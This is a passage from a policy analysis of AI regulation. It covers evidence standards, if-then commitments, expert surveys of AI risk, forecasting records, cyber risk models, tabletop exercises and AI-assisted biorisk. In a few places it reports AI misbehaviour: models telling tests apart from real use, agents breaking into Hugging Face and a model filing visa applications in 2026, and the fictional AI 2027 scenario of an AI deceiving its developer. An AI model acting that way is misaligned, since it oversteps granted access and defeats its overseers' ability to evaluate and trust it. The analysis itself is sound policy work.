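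The working group says it isn't accusing AI companies of having the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies. Some commenters on its draft still objected to the comparison because AI companies, unlike those companies, publish safety reports and frameworks voluntarily. That is a real difference, but a company that publishes voluntarily also chooses what to leave out and can stop at any time. The recommendation of disclosure with independent checks assumes only that a company could gain by withholding bad news, not that it is acting in bad faith.

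Other commenters wanted to see policy failures among the cases. The final report has short accounts of pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, all presented as successes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them, yet belts now save an estimated 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful. The group acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a state can enforce a building code or a seat belt law within its borders and people who buckle up lower their own risk, while AI crosses borders and nobody can opt out of its effects on society.

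In the report's main cases, regulation came too late, and in the short ones it worked. None of the cases involves an early rule that did more harm than good. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops would have been obvious candidates, since critics have long argued that strict rules kept useful products off the market. Without such cases, the histories are good evidence for disclosure, which places a fairly small burden on companies, but much weaker evidence for restrictions on what companies may build.

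### How a comparison steers the conclusion

People also compare AI to other things without checking whether the two share mechanisms. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "weapon" and "the new electricity". Many of them suggest a policy. If AI is a product, product safety law seems to fit, although it may miss dangers that arise during development and handles harm to fundamental rights badly. If AI is a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, secrecy and export controls seem natural. The electricity analogy suggests giving every household access to AI.

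Proposals for international AI bodies use comparisons in the same way, and anyone who argues for a particular model has already taken a position on what the problem is. An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests inspectors and dangerous material, a version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggests scientists who summarise evidence, and a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggests shared research.

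In court, the choice of analogy can affect who wins. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, which makes copying the central issue. Defenders of the technology compared it to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Under that analogy, training a model might be fair use, or copyright law might not apply to it.

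Framing has a limited effect, though. In a 2011 experiment that the Institute for Law & AI describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of the second group still preferred law and order. The effect may matter more when people know little about the subject. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, President Johnson's advisers debated Vietnam in 1965 partly by asking whether it was more like Munich or Korea. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, suggested that concessions invite aggression. Korea was a reminder that China might enter the war.

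One safeguard is to work through several comparisons and check whether they all support the recommendation. Applied to AI, the tobacco case suggests that companies will hide the danger, the seat belt case suggests that there will be a cheap fix people eventually accept, and the early internet suggests that there is little time to act. All three support learning more about the technology soon. People who agree on that still disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

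### The case for a high standard of evidence

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut those models down. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

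Days before the veto, seventeen researchers published the best-known version of this position, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard". A major law that misjudges the risk it addresses could do more harm than good. It might use up money and political attention that a better-understood danger needs, or give the public false confidence. It would also be hard to repeal once agencies, auditors and large companies had organised themselves around it.

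Proponents of this view ask for evidence of marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already allows. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner instructions that a search engine would also find, restricting the chatbot burdens its honest users and barely slows the poisoner. To justify the restriction, an analyst would have to show that the chatbot helps the poisoner more than the search engine does. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should leave existing regulation as it is until they understand these marginal risks.

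In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" can check how often it rained on days with that forecast, but nobody can do this for human extinction. A government that acted on such numbers would be imposing one group's guesses on people with equally good reasons to guess differently. If speculation were enough to justify a restriction, officials would also have no principled way to reject other speculative fears.

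The high-standard position leaves room for action, though it is easily caricatured as a call to do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues apply the standard to committal rules, and they also want more transparency from developers, early warning systems, reports of harm after release, and perhaps a register of capable models. They don't specify how strong the evidence must be or who decides when it is strong enough, so a legislator who wanted to delay indefinitely could cite their statement accurately. The newsletter Transformer observed at the time that many people calling for "evidence-based" policy doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe, and that their calls implied leaving such risks alone until more is known.

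### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize this position most fully in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They want policy to use evidence but argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. They can spot an openly racist sentence from a model more easily than the subtle associations that remain after developers train the model not to produce such sentences. Harms that have never happened before leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that success was part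 of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

The people who produce the evidence may also bias it. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found that the values stated in them were overwhelmingly about how well systems perform and much less about users' rights. They also cite a finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. These findings suggest that researchers will find the benefits of AI faster than its harms, even if every paper is honest and correct.

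Casper and colleagues turn the tobacco history against those who want more evidence before regulating AI. They set three statements side by side and invite readers to guess the sources: a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, a scientist's paper against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren's letter on SB 1047. The statements do sound alike, but people who are right to want more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling, so the resemblance is weak evidence of motive. It is more useful as a warning that "we need more research" is always true, so people can use it to delay any rule.

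People can also keep demanding evidence of a harm after that evidence exists. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford University, dismissed concern about discrimination by AI because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. Yet the working group in California, following an international panel of scientists, lists bias among the clearly established harms.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that the less anyone knows, the more a government needs process rules requiring developers to record and report what they find.

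They propose 15 objectives of this kind. One is a government institute to study AI risks. Nine would require developers to provide written records: a registration for each frontier model, its basic details and intended behaviour, an internal risk assessment, an independent risk assessment, a plan to reduce risks to society, reports on its effects after release, its security measures, the computing power used, and its shutdown procedures. Two would use these documents to hold developers accountable, by releasing redacted versions to the public and by letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The other three are labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

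Lawyers often advise engineers not to write down a danger, because an email about it can lose the company a lawsuit. Developers with a duty to document risks could not follow that advice. They would also have a reason to reduce the risks they describe, because a court may read their risk assessments.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that governments had yet to adopt many such rules. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 objectives fully in place, while Britain, Canada and the United States had only one, the government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare documents. Their count for the United States covers only federal policy, and California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report some incidents.

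To the objection that 15 duties would be a burden, they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things. That answer is fair for those companies but weaker for a smaller company that has promised nothing. The distinction between process and substance is also less clear in practice. Registering a model takes an afternoon, but an independent assessment could delay a release for months if the law required it beforehand, and delay was the largest cost in the earlier audit example. They also call the objectives "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government needn't decide first which risks are real, but whoever writes the assessment form must still choose what to ask about. These points affect the design of some of the objectives, but they don't show that ignorance is a reason to avoid collecting information.

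The sharpest accusation in *Pitfalls* is that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to AI or data companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the statement's website added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected their personal views, but it still didn't name the companies. Some of the researchers have since listed such ties in print, including Fei-Fei Li's at World Labs. Casper and colleagues are right that policymakers should have known about these interests, because the statement argued against early regulation of an industry in which some of its authors had a stake. However, *Pitfalls* identifies no undisclosed ties for the other twelve, and the argument about premature laws has to be judged on its merits.

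### The evidence dilemma and if-then rules

Both camps are responding to the evidence dilemma, in which a government must either act on weak evidence or risk harm by waiting. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers don't share, and add that competition between companies makes it worse. They also warn that acting too early may entrench a useless or harmful measure.

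A hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on. A rule costs $4 billion and would fully prevent an accident that costs $100 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Passing the rule now gains an average of 0.1 × 100 − 4 = $6 billion. Alternatively, officials could wait a year and pass the rule only if the danger shows itself. Ignoring false alarms, the expected gain from waiting is

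chance the danger is real × chance that evidence reveals it × chance the accident hasn't happened yet × (loss − cost).

The table assumes a 20% chance that a real danger causes the accident during the year of waiting.

| Choice | Chance that evidence reveals a real danger | Average gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | Not needed | 6.0 |
| Wait, with full evidence | 100% | 7.7 |
| Wait, while companies withhold information | 50% | 3.8 |
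| Require reports now for $0.1 billion, then decide | 90% | 6.8 |

Waiting a year is the best option if it is sure to reveal the danger, as supporters of a high evidentiary standard hope, but the worst if the evidence is as patchy as *Pitfalls* claims. A cheap reporting duty recovers most of the value of waiting, but only if it works well. If reports raised the chance of detection to only 70%, the gain would fall to $5.3 billion, and officials would do better to pass the rule immediately.

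A conditional or "if-then" rule is a middle course in which lawmakers or companies agree in advance how they will respond if particular evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint for governments that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate responses. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about the future can still agree on the plan. For example, someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon loses little by accepting strict rules that would apply only if it did.

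Companies were the first to try if-then commitments. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks contain them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises tighter security, limits on access and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Some of these commitments came into play that year, often when it was unclear whether their conditions had been met. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. An if-then rule therefore has to cover inconclusive test results, which reopens the dispute over how much evidence to require. A rule that applies safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is safe is precautionary,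 while one that applies them only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous sets a high evidentiary standard.

The "if" condition also depends on good measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. The company frameworks usually lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply. A legislature could improve on these frameworks by naming an independent tester and setting a deadline for the response. It could also use real-world events as conditions, since these don't depend on a test.

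The two camps overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both sides accept that knowledge of AI risk is thin, that developers hold much of it, and that more transparency would help. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which takes a broader view of evidence than Lofgren's letter did, counting theory, simulation and history as well as observed harm. Its example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and AI researchers have nothing comparable. The two sides still disagree about how much weight such predictions deserve and whether any substantive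 rule should come before observed harm.

Some of the missing observations came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a government website. Harmful acts by AI systems themselves can no longer reasonably be treated as hypothetical, although the claim in Lofgren's letter still holds in its narrow form, because no known AI incident has caused mass casualties. These cases are also hard to assess with a test of marginal risk that compares AI with search engines, because search engines don't take such actions.

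Neither incident was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, with AI systems operating outside anyone's control and no clear way to regain it. Someone who wants a high standard of evidence can therefore still oppose a law aimed at that outcome, but has a much weaker case against rules on what agents may access during tests. The visa episode also supports the complaint about selective disclosure, because the public learned of it from the developer, months after it began. If California had decided in 2024 that an AI break-in at another company would trigger an outside inspection, it would have had a response ready when one happened.

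## Expert surveys, risk models and scenario exercises

When a catastrophe has never happened, analysts usually have to ask experts to judge its probability, a practice called expert elicitation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of power plants. Experts know things that no dataset records, and they can estimate a rate years before anyone can measure it.

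Their answers also depend on who is asked and how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who volunteer for a survey may differ from those who decline (selection bias), and that a number mentioned early can pull later estimates towards it (anchoring). The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and the median answer was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

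### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

A Delphi study tries to correct some of these faults by questioning people several times. Participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the written reasons can show that someone misunderstood the question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 79% of them from Europe or North America, and 214 finished all three rounds. Each participant had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. The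 team invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form.

The panel rated 24 types of risk, with each expert rating severity only for the risks they knew about. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or led to the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

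| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
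| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts, its estimates fell for every risk but remained at 5% or more. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%, as did three of the risks in the table.

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The ranking also depends on the question. When the whole panel chose up to three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but only 20th by severity, perhaps because participants could also choose risks outside their own field.

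For nearly every risk, the median expert on the panel considered users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here, because the companies best placed to prevent harm don't suffer most of it. The panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has since compared those ratings with the contents of 684 federal documents.

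### What agreement among experts proves

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus when at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (Their supplement puts the second figure at 50%.) Where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of this gap, because a median of 5, the top of the scale, requires at least half the answers to be 5, while a median of 3 doesn't require half to be 3.

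The team set no criterion for consensus on severity, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The article gives no figures for how much participants changed their answers between rounds, so it is hard to tell whether the exchange of reasons persuaded anyone. Participants began the later rounds with their earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

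Experts who have read the same papers, and then one another's comments, can share a mistake, so even strong agreement among the 272 panelists wouldn't prove them right. Their answers aren't 272 independent observations, and repeating the survey with a new panel wouldn't fix this if its members had learned from the same sources.

The percentages in the table are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm. If, hypothetically, 30 of them had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and four had put it at 80%, the average would be 11%, although the typical answer was 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts did differ sharply in the probability they gave to the worst outcomes.

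Adding the risks up would also be a mistake. Eighteen risks of 10% each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but the same event could count under several headings, as when someone uses a dangerous capability in a cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues also warn that they never asked about the combined chance.

As a check, they compared the panel's figures with those from forecasting platforms and found them consistent "within an order of magnitude". That range is too wide for a cost-benefit test. Suppose the $500 million audit law is now weighed against a $100 billion catastrophe. At a 20% chance over five years, the average loss is $4 billion a year, and the audits need to prevent only an eighth of it to cover their cost. At 2%, the average loss is $400 million a year, which is less than the audits cost.

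The study is therefore more useful for choosing priorities than for deciding whether a particular rule is worth adopting. An official choosing which of 24 risks to investigate first can use the ranking even if every percentage is too high by the same factor. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is not an estimate of what a law would achieve, because each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic efforts" might include, and the team didn't ask which remedies would work.

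### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and its record

Specialists in AI risk know the subject but seldom have a record of accurate forecasts, which Saeri and colleagues list as a weakness of their panel. Superforecasters are generalists with such a record. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveys both groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025. LEAP includes computer scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

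LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so analysts can see who changed their mind and when, which a series of separate surveys can't show. The median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether this shift came from something researchers had learned or from an old habit of placing artificial general intelligence (AGI) some 15 to 25 years ahead.

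In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

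Most of LEAP's questions concern future years, so its record so far rests mainly on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by LEAP's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, concludes from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A tournament that the institute ran in 2022 had a similar result. Its superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score,

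(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On this question the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, close to the worst possible result. One miss proves little, because unlikely events do happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament.

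An analyst could reasonably move the panel's benchmark forecasts to earlier dates. The same correction doesn't apply to forecasts of harm, because harm also depends on who uses the AI, what they want and how well others defend themselves. An expert could underestimate how well AI will do on a mathematics test and still overestimate how many deaths it will cause. Specialists tend to give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and nobody can score either group on events that haven't occurred.

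LEAP has also shown how easily people misread a forecasting question. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks what percentage of the panel will choose each, in December 2030, as the best match for what happened. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" answers 30%, whether they are 99% sure or only 51% sure. These answers are predictions of vote shares, but the institute's first report presented them as the probabilities of the three futures. After criticism, the institute said it would correct part of the description.

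Forecasts can also be conditional, which suits the if-then rules that some governments and companies favour. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The participants predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. A panel of 18 is too small to settle such questions, but it can show where its members disagree. The institute has also asked conditional questions about biological risk.

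### Breaking a harm into steps

Few people can give a sensible answer when someone asks for the yearly cost of AI-assisted cybercrime. They may do better with smaller questions, such as how many criminal groups attempt a certain kind of attack. A stepwise risk model multiplies the answers together:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

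The nonprofit SaferAI led the most detailed published attempt of this kind for cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, covering cases from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state spying on another government. Each model has a baseline without useful AI and two estimates, one for the best AI of October 2025 and one for an AI that could solve every task in the chosen benchmarks.

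The table shows a simplified case with invented numbers, in which an attack has three stages and fails if any stage fails.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of passing the three stages | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Successful attacks each year | 100 | 270 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
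| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $324 million |

The loss grows 3.24-fold, although no single step doubles. Murray and colleagues calculate each step's share of such an increase by comparing the logarithms of the multipliers. Here the chance of success grows 1.8-fold, which accounts for half the increase because log 1.8 is half of log 3.24.

A model like this can help someone choose where to intervene. Halving the chance of passing any one stage halves the whole loss, so a defender can look for the stage where doing so takes the fewest resources. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* adds that a model may help identify a bottleneck, a step at which most attempts fail without AI. A test of whether AI can help with that step would be more informative to an official than a general test of programming skill.

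Multiplying the factors also compounds any errors in them. If each of the four could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the $324 million could be anywhere from about $20 million to $5.2 billion. Murray and colleagues handle this by asking each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each step from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using only one expert's ranges in each run keeps the estimates consistent with each other.

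The ranges matter because a lopsided one raises the average above the best guess. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the most likely number of attacker groups is 250 but it could be as low as 200 or as high as 900, the weighted average is (200 + 4 × 250 + 900) / 6 = 350. A reader who looked only at the best guess would underestimate the expected number of groups by more than a quarter.

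To add AI to the risk model, the team used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 practice hacking challenges, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. Experts looked at a particular task and estimated how each step would change if criminals had an AI that could solve it. Because the estimates are tied to tasks, an analyst can update the result for a stronger AI without convening the experts again. This stops working once AIs solve every task, and the benchmarks don't directly measure some of the skills in the risk models, such as deceiving a victim by email.

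The estimates are the weakest part. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a two-round Delphi study of one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine took part. (Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment.) Each expert had to give 50 estimates for that model alone, with reasons and ranges. One expert's value for a step with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard.

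For the remaining eight models, the team replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model playing five invented specialists. One human expert then looked for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences added up over the whole chain, and the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

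In seven of the nine models, AI as of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The loss fell in the other two, which cover espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. In the simulated experts' reasoning, unreliable AI could hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the statistical effect of the simulated experts' ranges being narrower than the baseline's. No single factor drove the increases across the models, so officials have reason not to watch only one factor, such as the success rate.

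The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that criminals can get past any safeguards on the AI. Both choices push the estimates up. Asking experts for averages may push the estimates down, since experts find it hard to account for rare attacks that do enormous damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the work mainly as a way to find out where experts disagree. For instance, two people who disagree about the danger of AI-assisted ransomware can go through the model's steps and find that they disagree only about how many new criminals AI would attract.

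They also want regulators to set limits in terms of expected harm, because a developer can keep an if-then commitment without knowing how much its safeguards reduce the risk. But under such limits, a developer could dispute every factor in the chain, and regulators would currently have little evidence to rebut it.

### Rehearsing decisions

Tabletop exercises can reveal steps that nobody thought to include in a risk model. In a typical session, facilitators give participants roles, such as a national security adviser or the head of an AI company, and describe an unfolding crisis. The participants discuss it and choose what to do with the powers their roles give them. The facilitators then decide what happens next, sometimes using dice, and describe the new situation. After several rounds, everyone drops their role and discusses what they had needed but didn't have.

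*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what facilitators learned from 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years, in which teams act as governments and companies developing increasingly powerful AI. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the game. International agreements appeared repeatedly but were hard to keep robust, and sudden crises could change the course of development. The facilitators also came to see cybersecurity as critical. Because these are the designers' own observations of a game they built, they are more useful for suggesting questions than for answering them.

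The RAND Corporation has run narrower exercises to see how the US government might respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. In one, called Robot Insurgency, players acted as senior officials during a wave of destructive cyberattacks whose source was unclear. They had to work out whether they faced a foreign state, a criminal group or AI systems acting on their own, because each called for a different response. Even an official who doubts the scenario can learn from it that the government needs a way to recognise an attack by an AI system that nobody is directing.

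Exercises are good at revealing an overlooked decision of this kind, and one session may be enough. Suppose California's officials had rehearsed a break-in by a developer's AI agents before SB 53 took effect. Someone playing the state's emergency director would have asked when the developer had to report it. A lawyer could then have read the text and found that the developer probably didn't have to, which is what happened with the Hugging Face breach in 2026. The finding would have held even if the players had thought such a break-in very unlikely.

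Scenario exercises can't estimate a probability in the same way. If 30 of 43 games ended in disaster, that wouldn't mean the real chance of disaster is 70%, because the designers chose how the AI behaves and how often the dice produce a crisis. Players may also take risks that real officials would avoid, since mistakes in a game harm nobody. Running more games would give a more precise estimate of how often the game ends in disaster, but wouldn't show how likely disaster is in reality.

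Written scenarios have the same strength and can also contain predictions that readers can check. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which was developed partly through tabletop exercises. It follows a fictional American company whose AI takes over more and more of the research needed to build better AI. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its most advanced system is deceiving it, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival close behind. The story then splits into two endings, one for each choice.

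The committee's decision is the useful part for a policy analyst, who can ask who would sit on such a committee in reality, what evidence it would see and whether any law would give the government a say. The full story is unlikely to happen as written. Even if each of 20 events had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all 20 happening would be only 12%.

In early 2026, the writers graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that the quantitative measures had advanced at about two-thirds of the predicted pace and that most of their other predictions were on track. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best published scores at that time were about 75%. If progress continued at this slower pace, an event that the scenario places two years ahead would take three. The grades can't confirm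 the later parts of the scenario, because the rate at which an AI's test scores rise doesn't show whether it would be willing to deceive its developer.

*AI 2027* therefore somewhat overestimated short-run AI progress, while LEAP's median expert underestimated it. Someone drafting a rule that will take effect in two years could test it against both forecasts and check whether its deadlines and definitions would still work if the faster forecast proved right.

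## From laboratory trial to risk estimate: the case of biology

Forecasts and risk models are more useful when an experiment can check part of them, and biology provides the fullest example. Researchers have tested AI on virology questions, asked experts how a high score would change the risk of an epidemic, and run laboratory trials to see whether AI helped novices. The results are mixed, and companies had to decide on safeguards before most of the results were available.

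### How experts linked a test score to an epidemic

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Troubleshooting of this kind is hard to learn from a textbook. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took.

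In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported how 46 experts and 22 superforecasters thought results on such tests would affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test.

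Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test on OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025.

The early result is better evidence that the experts misjudged the pace of AI than that an epidemic had already become five times as likely as their baseline, as a literal reading of their forecast would imply. The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, not an estimate of cause and effect. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists may also imagine AI that is better at everything else an attacker needs. If a model passes the test early without those other abilities, the 1.5% doesn't apply to it.

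### What safeguards might be worth

The institute also asked experts how much certain measures would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed that three measures were in place together. AI companies would have to keep their models' weights private (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove its safeguards). They would also have to block "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

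An analyst can turn the two medians into a rough number of deaths averted:

(1.25% − 0.4%) × 100,000 deaths = 850 deaths a year.

This figure is a minimum in one respect, because an epidemic counts only if it kills at least 100,000 people. At the US value of $10 million per death prevented, the safeguards would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year, but only if AI had the ability described in the scenario.

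The difference between the two medians is also only a rough guide to how far the experts thought the risk would fall. The hypothetical experts in this table give estimates with the same two medians as the study.

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.1 |
| Expert C | 6% | 0.3% | 5.7 |
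| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

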